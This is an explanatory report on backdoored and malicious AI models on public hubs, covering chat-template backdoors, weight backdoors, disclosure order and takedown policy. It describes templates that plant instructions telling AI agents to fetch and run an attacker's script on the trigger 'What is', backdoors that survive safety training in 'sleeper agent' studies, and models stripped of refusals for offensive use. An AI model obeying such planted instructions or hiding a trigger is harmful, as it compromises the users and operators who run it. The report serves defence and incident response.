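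A clean result can't prove that a model is safe, and no practical test could detect some backdoors. Khilar cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Some of the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, while another holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. None covers an attacker who has to plant the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data, which may be why the methods above work.

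### Demonstrations on hubs

In the best-known demonstration, PoisonGPT (2023), the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to state one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. According to Zeng and colleagues, the edited model did as well as the original on standard tests. A question on the chosen subject was enough to produce the false answer, without a secret phrase.

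Hugging Face doesn't remove every deliberately backdoored model. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two of their test models from the hub, and the scanner detected both. Both had the word "backdoor" in their names. Keeping them available seems right, as it does with harmless proofs of concept, because nobody is likely to use a model with such a name by mistake.

It is much less clear whether criminals have used weight backdoors. The four studies in the table all tested backdoors that researchers had planted. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, a security company's survey of the threat, lists malicious code on Hugging Face, attacks through users' prompts, a hijacked software package and tampering with models in online container registries. It doesn't list a hub model with a malicious trigger in its weights. The real attacks of 2025 and 2026 described earlier all relied on malware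 too. This lack of known cases is weak evidence that weight backdoors are rare, because the hub's scanners look for dangerous code and would miss them. But malware is easier to make and pays sooner, so attackers have had little reason to use weight backdoors.

### A backdoor that people can read

The template backdoors that Fogel and colleagues built are far easier to prove, and their experiment is a good model for testing any suspected trigger. They tested each of 18 models with both the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger phrase, using 500 questions per combination. The phrase alone made almost no difference to accuracy, and neither did the altered template alone. Accuracy collapsed only when the two were combined, so neither an odd phrase nor a clumsy template could explain the result.

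In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to put the attacker's web address in the model's answers. The address never appeared in the three harmless combinations. With both the trigger and the altered template, it appeared in about 90% of answers when the instruction was to show it openly, 81% when it was to hide it in a comment, and 67% when it was to encode it. Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests on three of the models with four programs for running them (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and the success rates differed by less than 5% on average.

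An investigator can prove a template backdoor without such statistics by comparing the template with the original company's, which shows both the trigger and the instruction. Restoring the original template removes the backdoor completely.

The comparison also flags harmless changes, since many organisations adapt templates for their own use. Attackers can disguise the trigger text to get past an automatic scanner. Still, in April 2026 all the GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a small team to read. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the study came out.

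### Whether later changes remove a weight backdoor

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. In 2024, Anthropic tried fine-tuning "sleeper agents", its name for backdoored language models, on good examples. It also tried reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a more specialised training method that improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models its developers tested.

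Repairing the suspicious weights may not remove the backdoor either. Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The method had found a trace of the backdoor, but the mechanism was elsewhere or had backups. After years of work on the problem in TrojAI, Reese and colleagues still call complete removal unsolved.

A falling attack success rate can also be misleading, because the model may still recognise the trigger but no longer act on it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) separates recognition from action by training its test models to produce a telltale phrase whenever they recognise the trigger. If the phrase keeps appearing after the harmful actions stop, part of the backdoor is still there.

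*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier research showing that fine-tuning can itself be the trigger. Such a model could pass every test on the hub and misbehave only after a user fine-tuned it.

There is only indirect evidence on whether a backdoor survives compression or merging. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted working backdoors in models whose main weights were stored at 4 bits each, so low precision doesn't prevent a backdoor. However, they planted them after compression, so the result doesn't show that an existing backdoor would survive it. Compression is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, so it would be surprising if it reliably removed a backdoor.

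The effect of merging is harder to predict. Averaging a backdoored model equally with its clean original halves every weight change between them, and the trigger may or may not still work. A weakened backdoor can still do harm, and scanners may be more likely to miss it.

Anyone responsible for a derivative therefore has to test it separately. Once the trigger is public, three prompts are usually enough if the backdoor is still strong, and about 50 if its success rate has fallen to 10%. A warning about a weight backdoor is much more useful if it includes the trigger, but publishing the trigger also lets other people activate the backdoor in copies still in use.

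### How much proof a takedown needs

A hub will rarely be able to show that an uploader planted a backdoor on purpose. The uploader may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Clean models also pick up accidental weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that association much like a planted trigger. Some developers add a harmless trigger as a fingerprint to recognise copies of their model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the company's scanner may miss these fingerprints.

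A change that looks like sabotage may be something a customer ordered. Bulut's backdoor redirected web requests, as a company would want if it were moving to a new internal address. When the description of the fine-tuning mentioned the redirect, the reviewing model flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models. Mentioning it didn't change the weights, so the weights couldn't have shown whether the redirect was malicious.

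Asking for proof of harm makes more sense than asking for proof of intent. A convincing report would name the exact revision, give the trigger and the test prompts, and compare the model's answers with and without the trigger. It would also include the claimed base model's answers to the same prompts, because if that model reacts the same way, the uploader probably didn't add the behaviour. Someone at the hub should then be able to repeat the test. If the harmful behaviour appears again and the model's page doesn't disclose it, the hub has enough evidence to disable the repository.

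Any scanner score now available is much weaker evidence than a trigger that works repeatedly. Suppose that one upload in 10,000 has a weight backdoor, and that a scanner performs as well as Bulut's did, catching 85% of them and wrongly flagging 2.2% of clean models. Only about 0.4% of its flags would be correct. If an investigator then tries a candidate trigger for one of the flagged models on three new prompts, as in the first row of the earlier table, and at least two of the answers are bad, the probability of a real backdoor rises to about 93%. With five prompts and at least three bad answers, it is over 99%. The one-in-10,000 rate is only a guess, however, and a natural trojan could pass the same test.

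There is a case for acting before anyone has proved that a model contains a hidden trigger, because people keep downloading it in the meantime. One successful trigger can do serious damage. Zeng and colleagues point out that a single short command can give an attacker access to everything an AI agent has permission to use. Disabling a repository is also reversible, so a model disabled by mistake is unavailable for days rather than lost.

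The case for waiting is that most early suspicions will be wrong and an accused uploader has no good way to refute them. A reviewer can rule out malware in a short script by reading it, but nobody can prove that billions of weights contain no trigger. If a scanner score were enough for a takedown, a rival could get a legitimate model removed just by finding a scanner that flagged it.

The second argument is stronger as long as the only evidence is a score. The hub can investigate, ask the uploader for an explanation and put a notice on the page without removing anything. The first argument becomes stronger once someone has produced a trigger that works. Repeating the test takes minutes, so the hub can disable the repository the same day and determine later who planted the backdoor.

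## Who should be told, and in what order

The person who discovers a malicious model is often an outside researcher, who can't take anything down. Hugging Face can disable a repository on its own site, but not the attacker's server or a copy on another hub. Several parties therefore need to know, and the order matters because some of them can stop the harm within hours and another may be the attacker.

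### What each party can do

| Party | What it can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The hub | Disable the repository, suspend the account and check its other uploads | It needs enough evidence to repeat the test |
| Other hubs with copies | Remove their copies | They may not know that they have one |
| Operators of servers the attacker uses | Shut the server down and save its files and logs | They may be victims themselves, or impossible to find |
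| The named uploader | Explain the upload, or recover a hijacked account | The uploader may be the attacker |
| The organisation whose name the attacker borrowed | Tell its users that the upload is fake and point them to the real model | It doesn't control the fake page |
| Makers of derivatives | Test or withdraw their own models | Many derivatives don't name their parent |
| National cyber-security teams | Warn companies and public bodies, and contact their counterparts abroad | They seldom have direct control over a hub |
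| Police | Demand account records and pursue the attacker | Investigations are slow and often cross borders |
| The public | Stop using the model and check their machines | The attacker can read a public warning too |

The five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026 involved most of these parties. An account called Mir2k uploaded two of them, each with a Windows trojan appended to the file. Their chat templates made the model begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. An account called timdedid uploaded the other three. The template in those models inserted an instruction for AI agents to download and run a script when a user's message contained "What is".

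That script was on an ordinary WordPress website that someone had broken into, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The website's owner was also a victim. Düzgün could not get a copy of the script, so its purpose is unknown. The owner or the hosting company might still have had one, so anyone asking them to take down such a file should also ask them to save a copy first.

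Sometimes there is no operator to contact. The Mir2k trojan received its commands through Tor, a network that can hide a server's location. The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 was easier to deal with. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* shows that the registration record for its server's address listed Amazon and a contact for complaints.

Reporters can easily forget to tell other hubs. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Ollama's library still offered a model from the account timdedid, with 173 downloads. Its file had the same SHA-256 hash as a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis. The account name was also the same on both hubs, so a search for the hash or the name would have found the copy.

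A report should cover the whole account as well as the harmful files. Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, and 12 of them were empty placeholders named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. If the hub had removed only the two harmful repositories, the attacker could have added harmful files to the others.

The uploader is the hardest party to place in the order. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes goober2, one of the models JFrog flagged in 2024, which tried to open a reverse shell. It apparently came from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made it. An uploader may also be a real developer whose account someone has stolen, and the thief could read any message sent through the hub. The hub is best placed to contact the uploader. It can disable the repository, check the account's login records and then ask for an explanation,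 preferably using a contact address that was on the account before the suspicious upload.

The impersonated organisation is usually easier to identify. The fake model of March 2026, the cryptocurrency-mining campaign that autumn and at least four of the five GGUF models all used the name Qwen, which belongs to Alibaba's family of models. Alibaba could not have removed the uploads itself, but it could have confirmed that they weren't its own.

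### Reporting a model to Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Moderation* describes a "Report the repository" option in a menu on each model's page. The person reporting chooses a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and writes a description. The form has no category for malware. Submitting it opens a public discussion, which the uploader can read. Reports about comments go to the company's moderation team for review instead. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, has a separate button for reporting malware to its administrators.

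Researchers who find malware on Hugging Face often write to its security team. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes writing to the team on 5 May 2026 about test-lora-weights, a fake add-on that collected information about its users' machines. Hugging Face had already flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. The report listed the harmful files, the commands they ran and the four addresses they contacted. Ali asked Hugging Face to remove the repository and review the account's other uploads, and offered to share the full test records.

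A reporter can start the public discussion without having contacts at the company, and it can warn visitors before the staff respond. Other users can check the claim and add their own findings. But people who download the model with Python code won't see the discussion.

The main risk is that the uploader sees the report before the hub acts. Attackers do return to edit their repositories. Mir2k changed the templates twice on 26 November. The first version looked for the model file in one fixed folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile. The uploader of the fake Qwen2 model saved five revisions within 11 minutes on its second day. An uploader this active could respond to a public accusation by deleting the repository, along with the evidence, and starting again under another name. Anyone reporting a model should save a copy of the exact revision before contacting anyone.

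The post on Düzgün's findings appeared on 27 November, the day after the scan, while all five repositories were still online. It included hashes and other indicators of compromise, detection rules and a free scanning tool, so people who already had the files could check their machines at once. But it also meant that, for up to two days, the attackers could know they had been found and still control their repositories.

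Hubs need to be told directly, even when a problem is already public. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face hosted thousands of models imitating real people without their consent, many of them meant for making sexual images. The models were still available more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face told Transformer's journalists to report such content on the platform or by email. After the journalists sent it a list of the models' addresses, it removed some but not all of them. Hubs may act more readily on malware than on disputed content, but a specific list is useful in both cases.

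The first sentence of the message should also state that the model attacks the person who runs it, because a moderator could easily mistake a malware report about an "uncensored" model for a complaint about its content. All five GGUF repositories advertised "uncensored" models, meaning models with their safety restrictions removed. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags of this kind in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

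### How soon to tell the public

Security researchers normally keep a software flaw quiet until the developer has fixed it, because attackers may not know about it and users can't easily stop using a library their own software depends on. The wait can be long. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, submitted one in Hugging Face's Transformers library to a bug-reporting programme in November 2024. The vendor rejected it that December, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Transformer-XL Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025). The organisation published the flaw more than 13 months after reporting it.

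Coordinators sometimes publish a warning before a fix is available. On 4 August 2026, CERT/CC notified Hugging Face of the flaw that made Transformers save code before asking for consent. No patch was available when CERT/CC published its notice, so it advised users to avoid using the affected function with untrusted models and to check their caches for unexpected files.

The attacker already knows about a malicious model and nobody needs it to keep working, while each day without a warning can add victims. The two Mir2k models gained 1,946 downloads in about five days, or nearly 400 a day, and the fake Qwen2 model gained 108 in three days, or 36 a day. Some of these downloads were probably automatic. A delay also means that people who already have the model change stolen passwords later.

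However, an early public post may lead the attacker to use stolen passwords sooner or delete evidence. If the finding is wrong, the post wrongly accuses someone of a crime, and a later correction may not reach everyone who read it.

The hub should be told first, because disabling the repository achieves most of what a quick public warning is meant to achieve. It stops all new downloads from that repository, whereas a blog post stops only those by people who read it. The post mainly helps people who have already downloaded the model, and it should follow as soon as the repository is down. If the hub doesn't respond, waiting about 24 hours before publishing seems reasonable for malware, since Hugging Face has usually acted on such reports within a day or two.

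There is a strong case for acting quickly when the payload is code. A test run can show harm within minutes, so a false accusation of malice is less likely, and a warning lets companies block the attacker's address. The people who found the fake Qwen2 model published advice for those who had already downloaded it only after the model was taken down.

If a payload gets past scanners in a new way, the researcher can publish the repository's name and the file's hash at once and keep the method private until the developers have fixed their scanners. The fake Qwen2 file used an old storage format that PyTorch could load but several scanners couldn't read. Publishing that method revealed little because academic research had already described it.

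A template backdoor can also justify a fast warning, because the harmful instruction is readable text and users can restore the original template. Publishing a common trigger such as "What is" gives other attackers almost nothing. A rare phrase is more sensitive, since an outsider could type it into a public chatbot that runs the poisoned model. But this would only set off the instruction the attacker had already written, and operators can search their own templates for the phrase, so publishing it will usually do more good than harm.

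Backdoors in a model's weights need more caution. Given the earlier scanner figures and the guess that one upload in 10,000 has a backdoor, publishing every flag would accuse about 260 innocent uploaders for each real backdoor. Even a working trigger doesn't show that the uploader planted the backdoor. Users also can't remove it by editing a line of text, and models derived from the upload may still contain it.

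For people who depend on a derivative, a proven weight backdoor is more like an ordinary flaw. A sensible compromise is to publish the warning first and the trigger later. The warning can name the affected revision and its hashes, describe the harm and advise people to stop using the model. The hub and the makers of known derivatives need the trigger privately so that they can test for the backdoor. Withholding it from everyone else for long is risky, because the attacker already knows it and the makers of unlisted derivatives can't run the same test without it. About a week would give the known makers time to act before the trigger is made public.

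### What shared guidance covers

The US cyber-security agency CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry. The playbook explains how to share information voluntarily with the agency and its partners. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident broadly, as an event that unlawfully endangers an AI system, other systems it enables or creates, or the information stored on any of them. *AI Incident Response*, a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, repeats this definition and gives a compromised model in the supply chain as an example. A malicious model from a hub therefore meets the definition once someone uses it. But a report to CISA doesn't replace one to the hub, because CISA can't disable the repository.

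The playbook relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about threats. That law was close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A federal AI task force was then discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. If the protections lapsed, company lawyers might be more reluctant to approve voluntary reports. Some organisations would still have separate legal duties to report.

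The government has also planned a centre for sharing information about threats to AI, the AI-ISAC. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the homeland security department, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber-policy office are to create it, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026 a CISA official called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

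Two other government efforts don't solve the problem either. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA has been missing from public discussions of the new task force. CISA does help run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse described in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), but Gold Eagle handles software flaws that advanced AI models discover, not poisoned uploads. Someone who finds a malicious model shouldn't count on any of these bodies to alert the other hubs.

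Industry guidance has a similar gap. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes backdoors among the incidents it covers and recommends that organisations decide in advance how quickly to disclose a compromise in their supply chain. But its six sample response plans deal with other attacks, such as poisoned training data and malicious prompts, and none covers a malicious model downloaded from a hub. Its division of duties between "providers" and "consumers" doesn't mention model hubs either.

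Still, some of its advice applies. The framework recommends saving copies of a model's weights before containing an incident. Its example plan makes the legal team accountable for messages to the outside world, which could delay a warning if a company discovers a bad model on a Friday evening. The framework suggests getting message templates approved in advance. A company could do the same for a short private report to a hub, so that staff can send it without waiting for a lawyer.

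### A worked order of notice

The timdedid campaign is a useful example because it involved two hubs and a hacked website. Suppose a researcher has just confirmed that the template is malicious, and nobody else knows.

**In the first hour,** the researcher saves the files, their hashes and the commit hash of each affected revision. The researcher first writes privately to Hugging Face's security team, naming the account and all three repositories and quoting the template so that staff can confirm the finding without running anything. The researcher sends Ollama a similar message with the hash of its copy, then asks the website's owner and hosting company to save the script and its access logs and take the script offline. Nobody contacts the uploader yet.

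**Within the first day,** Hugging Face disables the repositories, checks the account for signs of hijacking and asks the uploader for an explanation. The researcher tells Alibaba about the use of Qwen's name, sends the indicators of compromise to scanner developers and informs the national cyber-security team. The public warning goes out once both hubs have removed the model, or 24 hours after the first message if either has not. It describes what the model does and names the account without attributing it to anyone.

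During the first week, the researcher looks for derivatives and contacts their makers. Anyone who has lost money or data can go to the police, who will need the saved files. The hubs and the researcher keep searching for the same template and hashes under new names in case the attacker returns, as one did in the mining campaign. If the uploader turns out to be a victim, the researcher corrects the public warning wherever it first appeared.

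A backdoor in the model's weights would change this schedule. The makers of known derivatives would be told on the first day, because they need time to test their models, and the public warning would leave out the trigger until the end of the week.

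## What a model hub can take down

Hugging Face staff can respond to a malicious model by putting a warning on its page, blocking the files, deleting them or closing the uploader's account. Their choice also affects people who already have the model. An engineer who returns to the page a month after downloading it might find an explanation, a bare error message or a page that looks safe.

### What Hugging Face's policy allows

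Hugging Face's content policy, dated 10 April 2025, forbids content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" and content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them. Such content is "subject to immediate action", according to the text quoted in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas last captured the policy on 21 October 2026 and had recorded no changes.

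This clearly covers a code payload. It should also cover a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command, since that is a way of gaining unauthorised access. A backdoor that only makes a model state a falsehood, as in PoisonGPT, is harder to fit under either ban. Hugging Face could probably still act against it. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* explains that Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate content outside the listed categories if AI developments create new risks.

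ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* lists the possible responses. Hugging Face may ask the uploader to change the content. It may also lower the content's ranking, tag it "Not for All Audiences", restrict interactions, remove the content or disable access to it, and suspend or close the account. These responses are listed roughly from mild to severe, but staff don't have to start with the mildest.

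The milder responses suit disputes in which both sides are acting in good faith. Hugging Face said in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that it encouraged users and repository owners to settle conflicts together and intervened "only when necessary". With malware, asking the uploader for changes mostly warns the attacker, unless the attacker has hijacked a developer's account, in which case the developer will want to help.

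Lowering a model's ranking could be useful while staff investigate, though it doesn't stop a program that requests the model by name. In May 2026 a fake OpenAI repository carried malware that stole data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, before the hub disabled it. Someone had probably inflated those numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. The hub could take a new repository off the trending list when its downloads jump implausibly, and could do so on much weaker evidence than it needs for a takedown, because this would do little harm to an honest uploader. The policy also bans some kinds of metric manipulation, such as offering rewards for likes, according to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*.

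An uploader who disagrees with a decision can email Hugging Face's legal address with arguments and evidence. The company promises to review the complaint diligently and respond. The uploader can also go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for deciding a complaint, and that the separate terms of service let Hugging Face remove content at its sole discretion.

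Taking a model down without notice makes sense for malware, but the lack of a deadline for answering a developer's email is harder to defend. If a scanner wrongly flags an honest developer's model and the hub removes it, every product that downloads the model on demand may stop working until someone replies.

None of the listed responses involves telling people who have already downloaded the model. Under the policy, Hugging Face does notify a person who has made a copyright claim if the uploader validly contests it, and that person then has 14 US business days to take legal action. The policy has no similar step for notifying downloaders, even when Hugging Face has confirmed that a file steals passwords.

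### What each kind of takedown leaves behind

Programs usually request models through Hugging Face's Python library, which turns the hub's replies into error messages. Hugging Face's *Utilities* lists the errors for missing files, revisions and repositories, and *Source code for huggingface_hub.errors* includes one for disabled repositories.

| Action | What a visitor sees | What a program receives | What evidence remains |
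|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a warning badge | The usual page with a warning | The files | Everything |
| Removing one file in a new revision | The usual page without that file | "Entry Not Found" for the current revision; the file itself if it requests the old one | The file stays in the repository's history |
| Removing a revision from the history | The usual page with a shorter history | "Revision Not Found" if it requests that revision | Outside the company, only saved copies |
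| Disabling the repository | The model's name and a notice | "Access to this resource is disabled" | The hub keeps the files, but outsiders can't open them |
| Deleting the repository | A "not found" page | "Repository Not Found" | Outside the company, only saved copies |
| Suspending the account | Possibly the usual pages | Possibly the files | Account records and any repositories still online |

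A badge is the weakest of these measures because it leaves the download working. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the badge can take a few minutes to appear because the hub scans every file after each change, and a file without a badge may be waiting for a scan or may have caused an error. Even a completed scan can miss malware, as Trail of Bits confirmed with a test upload.

Still, badges are too common for the hub to treat each one as grounds for a takedown. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or about one in 27 (*4M Models Scanned*).

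Hugging Face advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". This works well for an honest mistake. But an attacker can also remove the file after a day of infections, and anyone who downloaded it earlier and comes back to check will see a clean page. The old revision may still be available, so a program that requests it by commit hash can keep downloading the malware. The hub could avoid misleading earlier downloaders by leaving a permanent note that an earlier revision was unsafe.

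Disabling the repository is much better because its page can stay up. The page for one disabled Hugging Face model, *azharmobinok/image2text*, still shows the model's name, tabs and number of likes. Below them is the notice "Access to this model has been disabled" and the reason, "Gated model without any content". On a malicious model's page, the hub could use the same space to tell earlier downloaders what the file did and where to find the indicators of compromise.

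That example also shows that a disabled model isn't necessarily malicious. The error message a program receives is even less informative, since the documented example gives no reason. The library's source code describes this error as one for a repository "disabled by its author". An engineer whose server stops with this message could reasonably assume that the developer has withdrawn the model, replace it and never check the server for malware.

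Programs can also use the hub's interface to check a repository's status without trying to download it. The interface has a "disabled" field, according to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api*. KIberblick used the interface to check on the malicious GGUF repositories. A company could run this check every night on all the models it uses, though someone would still have to find out why a model had disappeared.

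Deletion leaves earlier downloaders with less information. The library returns the same "Repository Not Found" error for a name that never existed, a misspelt name and a private repository that the user can't access. Owners can make their repositories private at any time, and other people who visit the address then get a 404 error, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*. An outside investigator therefore can't tell from the error whether the hub has taken a repository down or the attacker has made it private. The owner can also turn off a repository's discussions, presumably including one that accuses the owner of spreading malware.

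Suspending an account prevents new uploads under that name, but it doesn't necessarily take down the old ones. When a user with a locked account asked for advice on Hugging Face's forum (*Need Help*), someone replied that some of the user's public pages still seemed reachable. The hub therefore has to check that it has disabled the repositories as well. It also has to check other accounts for related repositories. After the fake OpenAI repository was discovered, researchers found six more with similar code, all under the account anthfu.

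When an attacker created the repository, the hub's best response is usually to disable it, state the reason on its page and suspend the account. Disabling already blocks downloads, so deleting the repository wouldn't protect anyone further, and it would remove the notice that an earlier downloader might find. The hub can also restore a disabled repository if it has made a mistake. The main drawback is the storage needed to keep the files, which is small for a single model.

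A hijacked repository is harder to handle. Suppose an attacker adds a malicious revision to a popular model that has been safe for two years. Disabling the whole repository would protect people who request the newest revision, but it would also block downloads for everyone who had specified a safe one. Once staff know which revisions are clean, blocking only the bad one would be better. Until then, disabling the whole repository for a few hours is probably worth the disruption, because an attacker who controlled the account may have changed more than one file.

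### When someone else registers an old name

Deletion can also create a new danger by letting an attacker take over the old name. Programs usually request a model by its account and model names, as in the fictional DentalAI/toothfAIry. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) use this example to explain the takeover in *Model Namespace Reuse*. Both work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

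In their example, hospitals and software projects use DentalAI's model toothfAIry to find cavities in dental images. DentalAI then deletes its Hugging Face account. Programs that request the model get an error, and the account name becomes available again. A stranger registers DentalAI, creates a repository called toothfAIry and uploads a malicious model. The old programs start working again, but they now load the stranger's files. The people who maintain them may think a temporary fault has fixed itself.

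After a model is transferred to another account, a stranger can take over its old name without users seeing an error at any stage. If another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. The redirect continues after the new owner deletes the empty DentalAI account. But once a stranger registers that account and creates a model with the old name, the hub supplies the stranger's model instead.

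Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. They looked for models whose original accounts no longer existed, registered an account name for each test and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell to their own server.

| Platform | What they found | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | The service still listed such models as verified. The test gave them access to a container with limited reach | Google now checks daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment |
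| Microsoft Azure AI Foundry | The test gave them the permissions of the machine running the model, a first foothold in a customer's Azure environment | They told Microsoft but reported no specific change |
| Kaggle, Google's data-science site | Several models in its catalogue had names that an attacker could take over | They reported no specific change |
| Open-source projects on GitHub | Thousands of projects referred to names that were open to takeover, including some well-known ones | Each project has to correct its own code |

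The researchers removed the backdoors after the tests. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025 and also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but that September they wrote that the risk still existed. Google's daily check is an improvement, but it leaves a gap of up to a day and doesn't protect anyone who downloads directly from Hugging Face.

The same attack could follow the takedown of a malicious model. Hugging Face deleted the accounts behind the mining campaign of autumn 2026. If their names became available, a second attacker could register one, recreate the account's repository and reach any server that still requested it. Hugging Face therefore shouldn't release the names of banned accounts. Saraf and Balassiano studied accounts that no longer existed, and they don't discuss whether Hugging Face also releases the names of accounts it bans.

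Users can protect themselves by specifying a commit hash. The stranger's new repository wouldn't contain the old revision, so the program would stop with "Revision Not Found" instead of loading the wrong files. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a checked copy in storage that the user controls, and searching code for old model names, including in default settings and comments. A commit hash doesn't help if the chosen revision was already malicious.

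The hub could solve most of the problem itself by never giving an old account name to a new user if other people had downloaded models from that account. Some names would go unused, and a person who deleted an account by mistake would need a way to recover it. These drawbacks are minor compared with asking thousands of projects to find and correct every old reference.

### Research uploads and temporary holds

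Hugging Face's ban on malicious code makes no exception for security research, so its staff have to decide what to do with a proof of concept. GitHub, the main website for sharing program code, has a written rule that allows "dual-use" content, which can help both defenders and attackers. This includes malware and exploits that people publish for research. GitHub assumes that people publish such projects with good intentions, but it bans using the site to deliver malware in an attack.

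If attackers widely abuse a research project, GitHub may restrict it, usually by requiring visitors to log in. It disables access or removes the project only as a last resort. GitHub tries to contact the owner, keeps restrictions temporary where it can, and offers an appeal. It recommends that researchers clearly describe any harmful content and give a contact address so that people can raise concerns with them directly. According to its appeals page, people can also ask GitHub to reconsider a decision not to act, which could help someone whose malware report a moderator has wrongly dismissed.

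But GitHub doesn't extend this tolerance to npm, the JavaScript package registry it owns, because people use npm mainly to install and run code. A model hub resembles both. Researchers read and compare models on Hugging Face much as they read code on GitHub, but a program can also download and load a model with one line of Python. For a file that runs code as soon as someone loads it, npm's stricter approach seems more appropriate.

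Hugging Face's existing gating feature could serve as a compromise. Only approved users can download files from a gated repository, and anyone else gets an error with a link for requesting access. Gating a harmless proof of concept would keep it available to people who build scanners while preventing a program from loading it by accident, which a warning label can't do. Gating would not make a payload that steals data acceptable, though, since an approved user could still run it by mistake.

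ClawHub, a public registry of skills and plugins for AI agents, has more detailed rules for cases still under investigation. Its *Moderation and Account Safety* says that staff may place a listing or a whole publisher under a "moderation hold" after a serious finding. They may then hide existing listings, or keep the publisher's new uploads hidden until someone has reviewed the problem. They can lift the hold if the finding was a false alarm.

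A ClawHub listing may be held, hidden, quarantined or revoked. The page doesn't define these states separately, but for all of them it advises users not to install the item unless the owner resolves the issue or moderators restore it. Owners can still see diagnostic information about their own held or hidden listings. If a scanner flags a version as malicious, the owner can download the scan results, correct the problem and upload a new version. Banned users can appeal through a form.

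Mir2k, the GGUF attacker, had 12 empty repositories in reserve. A hold that hid Mir2k's new uploads by default would have kept the public from seeing anything added to those repositories during the investigation.

Honest publishers need to see scan results to correct a false alarm, but attackers can use the same results to learn which part of the malware to disguise. A hub could give full results to established accounts and only a general reason to new ones. That would be unfair to some newcomers, but the fake models in the recent campaigns mostly depended on speed and borrowed names, so a short delay would hurt such an attacker more than an honest developer.

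ModelScope acted on complaints about the mining campaign, while Ollama still offered a malicious GGUF file that Hugging Face had already disabled. Two incidents are too few to show that ModelScope generally responds faster than Ollama, and Ollama may not have received a report about the file.

### Complaints about uneven enforcement

Hugging Face's critics mostly complain about models that help people attack others. The policy also appears to forbid these models. In early October 2026 the hub took down a version of the language model GLM-5.3 that its uploader, Audnai, had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration is a way of removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In November Stokel-Walker found that Audnai still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions to get its files. An account called dealignai offered one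 "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said tests had produced working ransomware and programs that record what people type.

Hugging Face did not respond to Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others online. The company has faced similar criticism before. It removed models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing but kept ones that did essentially the same with Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software behind it.

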